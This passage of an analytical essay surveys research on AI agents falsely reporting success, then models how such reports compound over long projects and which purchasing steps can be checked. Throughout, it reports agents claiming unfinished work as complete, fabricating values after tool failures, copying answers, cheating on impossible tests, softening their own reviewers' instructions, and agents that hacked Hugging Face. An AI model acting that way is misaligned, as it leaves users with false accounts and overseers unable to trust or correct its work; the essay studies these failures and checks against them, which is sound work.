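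In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) reran each benchmark's own grader on the agent's saved output. To avoid blaming agents for a benchmark's mistakes, they counted a claim of success as false only if the rerun confirmed the failure. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, five recent models reported between 25% and 63% of their confirmed failures as successes.

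They also checked how agents reached their answers on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks. They flagged runs in which the agent had copied an answer it was supposed to compute, or had written down a correct value that appeared in nothing it had read or run. This happened on 10 of 97 tasks for Claude Opus 5 and on 49 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a manual check confirmed all 49. The models may have worked out some of these values in their private reasoning, so a missing trace doesn't prove that they did no work. But a grader that checks only the answer can't distinguish these runs from ones in which the agent did the work.

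*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions, rather than tests, and counted the occasions when a developer objected to something the agent had done. According to Smyth and colleagues, inaccurate self-reporting accounted for 22.6% of those occasions. This method misses false reports that the developer believed, which are the most convincing ones.

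| Source | What counts as a false report | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | An incomplete review that claims to be complete or leaves out the gap | 80% of incomplete reviews |
| *Fabrication After Tool Failure* | An invented value or excuse after a tool fails | 10–25% of cases |
| Advani, only the agent can act | A claim of success that the system's state contradicts | 45–48% of failures |
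| Advani, the customer can act too | The same | 3% of failures |
| Sediqin and colleagues, Terminal-Bench | A claim of success on a failure that regrading confirms | 25–63% of failures |
| Tang and colleagues | A report that a developer disputes | 23% of disputed episodes |

The rates have different denominators, so averaging them would be meaningless. Most are shares of failures rather than of all tasks, so even an agent that lies about every failure will rarely file a false report if it rarely fails. Still, agents were most honest when a tool reported its own failure or a customer could take part, and least honest when the only sign of trouble was something they hadn't done.

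### Whether the rates are falling

In several tests, newer models make far fewer false claims than the models they replaced. On Terminal-Bench, Sediqin and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 reported 47% of its failures as successes, while its successor, Opus 5.5, reported 25%. Among OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 31% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The samples are small (20 to 51 failures per model), and only the OpenAI pair has confidence intervals that don't overlap. Another recent Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, falsely claimed success on 14 of its 24 failures (58%).

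The drop on Agents' Last Exam is larger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made confirmed false claims on 55 of 97 tasks, while Sonnet 5.5 made them on 4. Sonnet 5.5 fully passed only five more tasks (20, up from 15), so it must have made fewer false claims about the tasks it didn't pass.

Developers publish their own figures in system cards, the test reports released with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers a test in which a model summarises a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features. According to Digital Applied's (2026) review of the card, Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 3.7% for Opus 4.8 and 4.6% for Fable 5.

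On OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs, although its result on Anthropic's test suggests that the problem is nearly solved. The two tests measure different kinds of honesty. In Anthropic's test, the failures are visible in the session for the model to report. In OverclaimBench, the agent gets no error message about the 59 files it hasn't opened. A model trained to report the failures it sees may still not check whether it did everything it claims.

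Progress is uneven even in Anthropic's own testing. In a later card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often follows instructions to lie.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Those flags are not a count of false reports. OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 0.0% on a test that tempts models to cheat on hard problems. The AI news outlet Transformer explains that this test recreates the conditions of an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Transformer quotes Greenblatt as saying "I do not find it encouraging" that several specific misbehaviours went from common to almost absent in one generation. A drop that sudden may mean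 that a developer trained away the behaviours it measures, which would not necessarily reduce others much.

Evidence from ordinary use is similarly mixed. Tang and colleagues found that developers objected less often over time, but a growing share of their objections were about inaccurate self-reporting. Agents are improving, but their reports seem to be improving more slowly than the rest of their work.

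### Whether the agents could have done the work

These rates don't show why an agent left the work undone. As Greenblatt argued in the comments on his essay, an agent's poor work for users is much weaker evidence about its own schemes if the agent could have done better.

Every folder in OverclaimBench fit into the amount of text that each of the eight proprietary models can take in at once, so lack of room doesn't explain overclaiming among them. The billing service came to about 17,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or 3.5% of the smallest model's capacity. In one run, Fable 5 still opened only 41 of the service's 100 files, missed all four defects and reported that it had read the full source.

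The agents also did much better when told to organise the work differently, which shows that they had been capable of it but hadn't organised themselves to do it. In 1,200 further runs, Smyth and colleagues either required six models to hand parts of the review to subagents (copies that work on a piece of the job and report back) or forbade it. When subagents were compulsory, Opus 5's incomplete reviews fell from 28% to 6%, and the share of defects it reported rose from 70% to 96%.

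Agents completed more reviews when they had to use subagents, but they were no more honest about the reviews they left incomplete. Of those, 94% were misleading when subagents were compulsory and 81% when they were forbidden. This comparison is a little unfair, because the subagents had finished many of the easier reviews, which were therefore not counted. Over all runs, making subagents compulsory reduced misleading reviews from 46% to about 30%, because fewer reviews were incomplete.

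More capable models weren't more candid about incomplete reviews. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 ranks it no higher overall than Fable 5, yet Fable 5 was misleading in a larger share of its incomplete reviews. Among OpenAI's three models, Sol finished far more reviews than Terra but was just as likely to mislead when it didn't finish. If false reports came from a lack of ability, we would expect more capable models to make fewer of them per incomplete review.

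Agents that misreport their work can also admit it when asked. Greenblatt gives two more examples in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. One agent ran a script to set up new machines, saw it fail with errors and told him the job was done. When he found the machines weren't working and asked about it, the agent knew that the script had failed. He asked another agent to merge several solutions to a problem, and it didn't flag that one of them was blatantly cheating, but it identified the cheating at once when he asked. Both agents were already able to report honestly the first time.

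A direct question may bring out something the agent already had in mind, but it can also make the agent check its work for the first time. Greenblatt isn't sure whether the knowledge was readily available to the model before he asked.

There is also good evidence that agents judge their own work poorly. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a flawed proof, with no other files, and asked it to sign the proof off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form and then said it had checked the argument line by line. It had apparently recognised a familiar proof and described that proof instead of the one it was given. A model that makes this mistake may not detect that its report is false.

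Models do little better at judging other agents. Advani asked five models to identify false successes, using five styles of prompt and the full task description. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 on the customer-service runs, and they scored only 0.54 on the second benchmark. They relied on confident closing language instead of checking what had changed in the system. If a separate model given the full task description can barely tell a false success from a real one, the agent that did the work may not be able to either.

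Bluffing and cheating also seem to go together. In tests of 20 models, those that most readily invented instructions for a nonexistent command-line tool were also among the most likely to cheat on a coding task with an impossible test. The cause could be a general willingness to bluff rather than a lack of skill at particular tasks. But the models with the most extreme results account for most of the correlation, and the correlation was weaker with a cleaner test of overconfidence. It may also arise because some companies work harder than others on both problems.

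On balance, misdirected effort explains the unread files better than inability does, but inability explains the flawed proofs and undeclared tool failures at least as well as misdirected effort does. Most long projects contain both kinds of failure.

### Random errors and one-sided reports

Inability can itself take different forms. An agent may make the same mistake every time, or it may be erratic. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates the two by splitting a model's error into bias, its average deviation from the right answer, and variance, its inconsistency from one attempt to the next:

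error = bias² + variance

The share of the error that comes from variance is called error-incoherence.

Suppose two agents have each done 60% of a job, and each reports on it many times. The first always reports 100%. Its bias is 40 points and its variance is zero, so its error is 40² = 1,600 and its error-incoherence is 0. The second reports 100% half the time and 20% the other half. Its reports average 60%, so its bias is zero, but its variance is 1,600, so its error is also 1,600 and its error-incoherence is 1. The agents are equally inaccurate, but a user could learn to discount the first agent's reports by a fixed amount, while a single report from the second is of little use.

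*The Hot Mess of AI* predicts that failures caused mostly by bias will look like the pursuit of a wrong goal, while those caused mostly by variance will look like industrial accidents. The paper builds on a theory that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. In a synthetic experiment, variance became the main source of error as models grew larger. If real agents develop in the same way, even very capable ones could be prone to accidents on long tasks. That would support the argument that faking success limits dangerous autonomy, because an erratic agent would be unreliable no matter whom it worked for.

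Current agents seem to fail in different ways when they do a task and when they report on it. Their results on the same task vary from run to run. Sediqin and colleagues had five models repeat 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam five times each, and 18% to 46% of the tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail. In a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time.

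Agents' reports are much more one-sided than random errors would make them. An agent that made random errors would sometimes finish a job and say that it hadn't. OverclaimBench doesn't count such cases, so it can't rule them out, but Greenblatt says he virtually never sees an agent volunteer that it may have done a job badly. When his agents do admit to failing, they tend to blame something outside their control.

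An unreliable agent that always reports success is hard to manage because its reports don't show which attempts failed. Running a task several times and keeping the best attempt may fix this, but only if someone can tell which attempt is best.

### What prompts and reviewers can fix

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent what to do when it fails. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* audited nine prompts and found that none told the agent what to do if a tool failed. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut dishonest answers to about a tenth, and the same sentence worked in three other agent set-ups. Much of the fabrication must therefore have come from unclear instructions, since one sentence would hardly stop a model determined to deceive. An AI directing other agents could add the sentence as easily as a human user could.

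Far stronger instructions did not stop this behavior in Greenblatt's long projects, and even the prompts and reviewers he tailored to each problem only partly fixed it. A very thorough checklist had helped with Opus 4.5 but made Opus 4.6 less productive overall, because the model spent too long on the steps. Greenblatt settled on a shorter checklist and moved more of the checking outside the agent. A planning agent split the project into small tasks, reviewed each result and issued a new task for whatever was missing. Giving the remaining work to a fresh agent often helped. Sometimes several agents did the same task in parallel and a reviewer chose the best attempt.

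Review can work even if the worker stays dishonest, as long as the reviewer can see what is missing, so it is weakest where the work is hardest to check. Agents that appointed their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the review more lenient. Greenblatt also noticed that reviewers were somewhat worse at judging a project's quality if the project had already been running regular reviews. He presumes that the work had in effect been optimised to get past one kind of review, and that this carried over to another.

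Advani had more success with much simpler detectors, based on little more than word frequencies, which scored 0.83 on the customer-service runs and 0.95 on the second benchmark. For the same number of alarms, they caught four to eight times as many false successes as the best AI judge. However, they need calibrating for each kind of work, which requires past runs whose real outcomes are known. A company that handles thousands of similar customer requests has plenty of these, but a person or AI attempting a large project for the first time does not.

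## How errors and false reports add up over long tasks

A long project can fail even if the agent gets nearly every step right, because one bad step may be enough to ruin it. Simple arithmetic shows how fast this risk grows and why it matters whether the agent admits its failures.

### The chance that every step works

Suppose a project has n steps and works only if all of them end up right. Let p be the chance that the agent does a step properly the first time. If it fails, let r be the chance that somebody (the agent itself, another agent or a person) finds the failure and repairs it in time. A step can then end up right in two ways. Either the agent does it properly, with probability p, or the agent fails and the repair works, with probability (1 − p)r. If steps succeed or fail independently of each other, the chance that the whole project works is

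(p + (1 − p)r)ⁿ

With p = 0.95, an agent fails on two or three steps out of 50, on average. The project's chances then depend on r.

| Chance of repair (r) | Each step ends up right | All of 50 steps | All of 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 8% | below 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 28% | below 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 99% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.98 | 99.9% | 95% | 61% |

The share of steps that stay broken is (1 − p)(1 − r), so halving the share of failures that go unrepaired helps exactly as much as halving the failure rate. To have an even chance of finishing 50 steps with none left broken, this agent needs an r of about 0.72. As the last column shows, checking that is good enough for a small project may be far too weak for a large one.

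### How a false report prevents repair

Nobody repairs a failure they don't know about. To see what false reports do, we can split r into parts. Let h be the chance that the agent admits a failure, v the chance that a check catches a failure the agent has reported as a success, and m the chance that a repair works once somebody knows it is needed. Then

r = (h + (1 − h)v)m

In a hypothetical 50-step project, two agents are equally skilled, with p = 0.95, and their repairs work 90% of the time. One agent admits 90% of its failures, while the other admits 20%, roughly the share of incomplete reviews that agents admitted in OverclaimBench. The other numbers are made up.

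| Checks on reported successes | Project works if the agent admits 90% of failures | Project works if it admits 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None (v = 0) | 62% | 12% |
| Weak (v = 0.3) | 66% | 22% |
| Strong (v = 0.95) | 77% | 71% |

Without checks, the less candid agent makes no more mistakes than the more candid one, but its project is about a fifth as likely to work. Candor makes little difference when checks are strong.

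A few hard-to-check steps can therefore account for most of the risk of failure. Suppose r is 0.98 on 40 of the steps and only 0.2 on the other ten. The project works 64% of the time, and nearly all of the failures come from those ten steps. These figures assume that the agent attempts every step, but faking a step without attempting it lowers p as well as r. If p falls to 0.5 on the ten hard-to-check steps, the project's chance of working drops below 1%. This is about the best case for the argument that faking limits dangerous autonomy, since the project almost never succeeds even though the agent is excellent at four fifths of the work.

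### Spare parts and repeated mistakes

Few real projects need every step to go right, though. If the 50-step project can survive any three failures, its chance of working without repairs rises from 8% to 76%. People who run projects routinely build in this kind of slack by ordering spares, using a second supplier or leaving extra weeks in the schedule. An AI that knew its subordinates were unreliable could do the same, though it would need extra money or time. Slack is much less useful against an agent that fakes the same kind of step every time. For example, a second supplier doesn't help if the agent skips the inspection on both deliveries.

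Failures also cluster in certain projects. Suppose an agent gets every step right in half of its projects and 90% of steps right in the other half. Its average is still 95%, but it now completes 50 steps without a failure about half the time, instead of the 8% expected if failures were independent, because the failures are concentrated in projects that would almost certainly have had at least one anyway.

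The same clustering makes failed steps harder to repair, because an agent that tries again often fails again. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 software tasks. When an AI attempted the same task several times, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent may well miss the same things.

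### A constant rate of failure

It is hard to apply the formula to a real agent because nobody knows how to count steps. Writing a function could be one step or twenty. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids this by measuring tasks in the time a skilled human would need. In Ord's model, the agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of that time. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive sample:

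success rate = 2^(−t/T)

Here t is the length of the task and T is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. This is the chain formula with minutes as steps. It doesn't separate p from r, because it includes only fatal mistakes, and a mistake that the agent repairs along the way isn't fatal.

The best public models now have a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's newest checkable tasks, meaning they succeed half the time on tasks of that length. Under Ord's model, such an agent would be 80% reliable on tasks of up to about 9 hours, but 99% reliable only up to about 23 minutes. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so the agent would complete a 54-hour task a quarter of the time. On a 270-hour task, which is about seven weeks of full-time work, it would succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

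Ord's model fit METR's original results about as well as METR's own more complicated curve. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

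Humans seemed to do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's tests, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would predict 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives of an hour and a half.) People may be better at fixing their mistakes, or the results may just combine strong and weak performers, with the strong ones accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

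In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which can be written as

success rate = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

With k = 1 this is Ord's original model. With k below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and for humans, at about 0.37. That makes agents better at very long tasks than Ord had thought, but worse at short ones.

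METR uses yet another curve, the log-logistic, for which METR (2026) gives a formula that converts the 50% horizon to any other level of reliability. It has a steepness parameter, β. Setting β to 1 reproduces the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, the three curves imply very different things:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 270-hour task |
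|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 0.1% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 6% |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes | 9% |

The log-logistic fits METR's data slightly better than the Weibull, though Ord finds the Weibull more plausible in advance. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, and they will probably stay that way for a while. In a list of caveats for METR (2026), Kwa estimates that measuring these horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of the tasks broken or mislabelled. Nobody has fitted these parameters to the newest models at 27 hours, so the table is only a rough guide.

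### Whether agents recover

A falling failure rate could mean that agents recover from mistakes, but it could also arise if some tasks are easier per minute than others, as Ord pointed out in the original paper. Agents fail quickly at the harder tasks, so the attempts that last longer are mostly at easier ones.

Success on long coding tasks is better evidence that agents recover from errors. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. If such a task took 500 small actions, all essential, an agent that never repaired its failures would have to get 99.86% of them right for even odds of success. An agent that repaired 95% of its failures would need to get only about 97% right the first time. The second agent is much more plausible, particularly because an agent can see that something is wrong when its program crashes.

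Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how well models carry out a long series of very easy steps. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to a set of five-letter words. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group they tested, had less than a 50% chance of still being right by turn 15.

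Part of the cause was that the models' own mistakes led to more mistakes. The researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were. Neither using larger models nor telling models to check their own answers solved this. If real agents worked like this, a false report would hide one failure and make later ones more likely.

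However, models that reason before they answer did not have the problem. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate whether all the earlier answers in the record were wrong or all were right. When Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 of them with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These were the leading models of 2025, and today's agents all reason before they answer.

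This is encouraging for anyone who wants agents to do long tasks, but it isn't quite recovery from mistakes. The reasoning models didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which is a sensible way to avoid old mistakes when all the inputs are still available. On a large project, an agent often can't start again from the inputs. If an earlier agent reported that it had tested a batch of components, a later one has to believe the report or redo the tests. Sinha and colleagues' main measure also counts a run as failed from its first mistake, even if the model later corrects it, so the results can't show how well models correct their mistakes.

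A small improvement in accuracy can greatly increase the number of steps an agent can complete. If no errors are repaired, an agent that gets 99% of steps right has even odds of completing 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has even odds of completing 693. Progress that looks negligible on single steps can therefore make feasible a project that was hopeless a year earlier. Repairing more errors has the same effect, so if a developer could get agents to admit most of their failures, allowing them to be fixed, the limit on long schemes might disappear quite suddenly.

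### What METR measures

METR's time horizons are the best available evidence on how long a task agents can complete. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task. It averages the times of those who succeed. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results to find the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

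A program scores most of the tasks, and METR's staff look for reward hacking and rescore runs where necessary. A false report therefore doesn't raise the agent's score unless it gets past both the program and the staff. In that sense, time horizons already reflect the harm that faking does to checkable work.

By early 2026, the old set of tasks was nearly too easy to measure what models could do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November 2026, METR published results on new, much harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Models usually match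 or beat the skilled humans who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

At that pace, the 50% horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) in nine or ten months. If the failure rate is constant, agents would reach 99% reliability on 27-hour tasks about 22 months after they first reached 50%, or about three years after on the Weibull curve. Those delays are long by the standards of AI, but they aren't a permanent limit.

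The results are weaker where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. They considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Earlier in the year, Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks in METR's (2026) tests that no public model had solved before, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

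Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The rate of improvement is much harder to determine. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on work that is harder to verify. Matt Putz, one of the METR report's contributors, expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

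Poor judgement affects a long project much as faking does. An agent that can't tell a good test from a bad one will also miss other agents' failures, so r will be low even if every agent reports truthfully.

### From software to logistics

There are several reasons to doubt that an agent with a 27-hour time horizon on software tasks could also do 27 hours of purchasing, shipping and installation.

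METR's original study rated tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as irreversible mistakes, attempts that each use up scarce resources, and difficulty telling whether your own actions caused something. Most of these apply to buying industrial equipment. Agents did worse on messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and neat ones. METR later found that agents also do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score.

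Kwa reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks, partly because of poor perception. That ratio may well have changed, but if it still held, a 27-hour software horizon would correspond to 16 to 40 minutes of clicking through suppliers' websites. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

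Agents also do worse on real work inside AI companies, which is still mostly digital. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's own researchers use agents, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a human two to four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from other benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the internal horizons are only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the estimates for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

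These numbers may understate agents' ability, since some of the tasks that researchers delegate may be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. They also don't fit a constant failure rate. If the rate were constant, an agent that completes 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours would be 80% reliable on tasks lasting close to an hour, not 12 minutes. If both figures describe similar agents, agents must fail many real tasks for reasons that have little to do with length, such as a misunderstanding at the start. Splitting a project into shorter tasks wouldn't prevent those failures.

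Logistics may not have a meaningful time horizon. The measure works only if tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AIs. Nguyen and Fithian found that this holds well across METR's software tasks, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder. But they cite METR's finding that human time poorly predicted AI success in understanding videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant work. They also see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with length for tasks longer than those METR has today. Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which equal steps always mean equal improvements.

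Other critics think METR's figures are too low. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with the success rates of METR's human testers instead of a fixed 50%, and finds horizons that rise much more steeply. Comparing models with humans is fair for logistics too, because human purchasing departments don't succeed every time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time barely changed in any version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

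The software results do show that agents can keep long, complicated work on course when they can see their own errors. That skill would be useful in any large scheme. But most projects that take people months involve working with others, whereas METR's tasks are all self-contained, and none requires an agent to notice that a supplier is lying.

A large purchasing project may also be more like hundreds of short tasks than one very long one, in which case METR would not count it as a long task. Suppose an agent has to place 200 orders, each of which would take a person half an hour, and its horizon for this work is a generous 27 hours. Two or three orders will go wrong if the failure rate is constant, or about 12 if failures follow the Weibull curve. In either case, a buyer who counts the deliveries can reorder whatever is missing, but one who relies on the agent's reports may not learn that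 anything is missing until assembly stops.

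## Which steps of buying and building can be checked

A purchasing project can survive more faking when somebody can check more of its steps in time to fix them. The reader who challenged Greenblatt thought military procurement was full of hard-to-check tasks, but didn't list any. Going through an ordinary purchase one step at a time makes the claim easier to judge.

Suppose a company wants a small server room with 20 servers, a cooling unit, storage for backups, and batteries that take over when the mains power fails. It gives the job to an AI agent that reports to a busy manager.

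### Delayed, costly and impossible checks

Work can be hard to check for three reasons. A check is delayed if the answer will emerge by itself later. A company must wait five years to learn whether a new server will last that long. A check is costly if the answer is available now to anyone who pays for it, as when an engineer can test every cable joint for a day's fee. Work is uncheckable if no amount of time or money would settle whether it was done well. For example, the company will never find out whether it would have been happier with a supplier it rejected.

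Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, draws a related distinction. A task is fully verifiable if the request itself determines the right answer, ideally verifiable if some missing information would determine it, and unverifiable if the answer depends partly on taste. Most tasks in the server room project are ideally verifiable. For example, whether a supplier is solvent is a fact even if the buyer doesn't know it. But this category includes both facts the buyer could look up today and facts that will emerge only in three years, when it may be too late to repair a fault.

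The grades in this table are rough judgements about a purchase of this size.

| Step | Can anyone check the result? | How soon? | At what cost? | Can the buyer undo a mistake? | Who gains by deceiving the buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating needs | Partly | After a trial, or months after the room opens | Moderate | Easily before signing, expensively after | Sellers who want a bigger order |
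| Choosing suppliers | Prices and terms, yes; whether a rejected bidder would have done better, no | At once for prices | Low | Until signing | Bidders, and staff who take kickbacks |
| Checking suppliers | Licences, yes; reliability, only through dealings | Minutes for a licence, months for reliability | Low for a licence | Until the company depends on the supplier | Suppliers with something to hide |
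| Contracting | The wording, yes; the gaps, often only in a dispute | Days, or years | A lawyer's fee | Only if the other side agrees | Suppliers |
| Paying | Yes | The same day | Very low | Sometimes | False suppliers and dishonest staff |
| Inspecting deliveries | Number and model, yes; hidden defects, sometimes | Minutes, or months | Low for counting, high for long tests | Usually, by returning the goods | Sellers of used or fake parts |
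| Installing | Mostly | Hours, if an engineer watches and tests | Moderate | Usually, but not after a fire | Contractors who cut corners |
| Maintaining | Backups and batteries, yes; future reliability, only by waiting | At each test, or at the next failure | Moderate, but it recurs | Not if data is lost | Firms that bill for work they skip |

Somebody gains by deceiving the buyer at every step, which is rarely true of software tasks.

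### Deciding what to buy and from whom

The National Audit Office (NAO), which scrutinises British public spending for Parliament, drew on more than 200 of its own reports for *Managing the commercial lifecycle* (2025). Some of the projects it describes were in trouble before anyone had ordered anything. The Ministry of Justice wanted new electronic tags for offenders and assumed courts would use location tracking heavily, but ran no pilot to test this. It learned early that nothing on the market would meet all its objectives, yet it went on to write about 900 detailed requirements. In another case, a public agency ended a 14-year contract for decommissioning nuclear reactors nine years early because of a "significant mismatch" between the work in the contract and the work needed.

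An agent could easily fake this step for the server room by writing a confident specification for 20 servers without asking any department what it runs. The document would look much the same as one based on proper research.

An agent may do the research and then ignore it. *Anchor* (2026) describes a test in which an agent worked out that existing stock covered the only order it should accept, then created a purchase order anyway. A program can check the price, quantity and delivery date on a purchase order almost instantly. The program in this test could also detect that the purchase was unnecessary, because the designers had set up the stock and knew the right answer. A company reviewing a plausible order for 20 servers has no known right answer to compare it with.

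When the company chooses suppliers, price is the easiest factor to compare and can count for too much. The Home Office once awarded contracts for asylum housing by reverse auction, where bidders undercut one another. According to the National Audit Office, this produced unsustainably low bids, and the Home Office later estimated that like-for-like replacement contracts should cost at least 20% more.

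Suppliers' reliability is harder to compare. *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace with 831 suppliers, requires agents to track what each supplier delivers, remember it and replace the unreliable ones. A company buying its first server room has no such history. It can ask a second AI to review the agent's choice, but this may not help if the reviewer only reads the agent's report. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), models gained more from checking answers to Sudoku and certain mathematics problems than from checking answers to questions where checking takes the same knowledge as answering. To learn whether a supplier delivers on time, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the report, perhaps from former customers.

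The weaknesses of a contract may not matter until something goes wrong. When the British contractor Carillion was close to collapse, the government had 65 contingency plans from 26 public bodies, so it could refuse Carillion's request for £223 million, and almost all public services continued without interruption. Made-up plans would have looked just as good until they were needed.

### Paying and taking delivery

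Paying is the easiest step to check, since a simple program can compare the invoice with the order and the delivery note. People still get away with false invoices for a long time. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Billing fraud, such as invoices from a company that exists only on paper, went undetected for a median of 14 months. The study includes only frauds that were caught, so the typical fraud may well last longer.

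Good paperwork is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. In 39% of the cases, the fraudster had created false physical documents. Active methods such as monitoring and reconciling accounts found fraud up to four times as fast as waiting for it to come to light. But tips exposed 43% of the cases, more than any other source, and more than half of the tips came from employees. A purchasing department staffed by agents would lose those tips unless the agents reported one another, and so far agents have seldom volunteered bad news even about their own work.

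Checking the condition of delivered goods is harder than counting them. In 2025, customers in several countries discovered that hard drives they had bought as new were used. TechSpot reports that many had already run for 15,000 to 50,000 hours, or about two to six years of continuous use. heise online's *"End-to-end fraud" with hard drives* explains that the fraudsters had wiped the drives' standard health records, and that most retailers were probably unaware of the fraud, at least at first. It emerged only because Seagate drives keep other operating data that is hard to erase. Toshiba and Western Digital drives lack this extra record, so fraud is harder to prove with them. Still, most of the defrauded customers were able to return their drives. A much simpler check also worked when a sales manager in Malaysia noticed that some prices were suspiciously low, which led investigators to a counterfeiting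 workshop.

Honest suppliers deliver faulty machines too. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) describes defective chips in Google's data centres that had passed the manufacturers' tests. Some of these chips return wrong results without any error message. For one type of server, a few days of testing before use caught only 12% of the defective machines. Google found the rest once they were in use, through further tests, investigations of suspicious events and checks built into its software.

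In total, about 0.39% of those machines were defective. At that rate, a company with 20 servers has about a 7% chance of getting at least one defective machine, a risk it might reasonably accept. A company buying 10,000 servers should expect about 39 defective ones.

### A server room that burned

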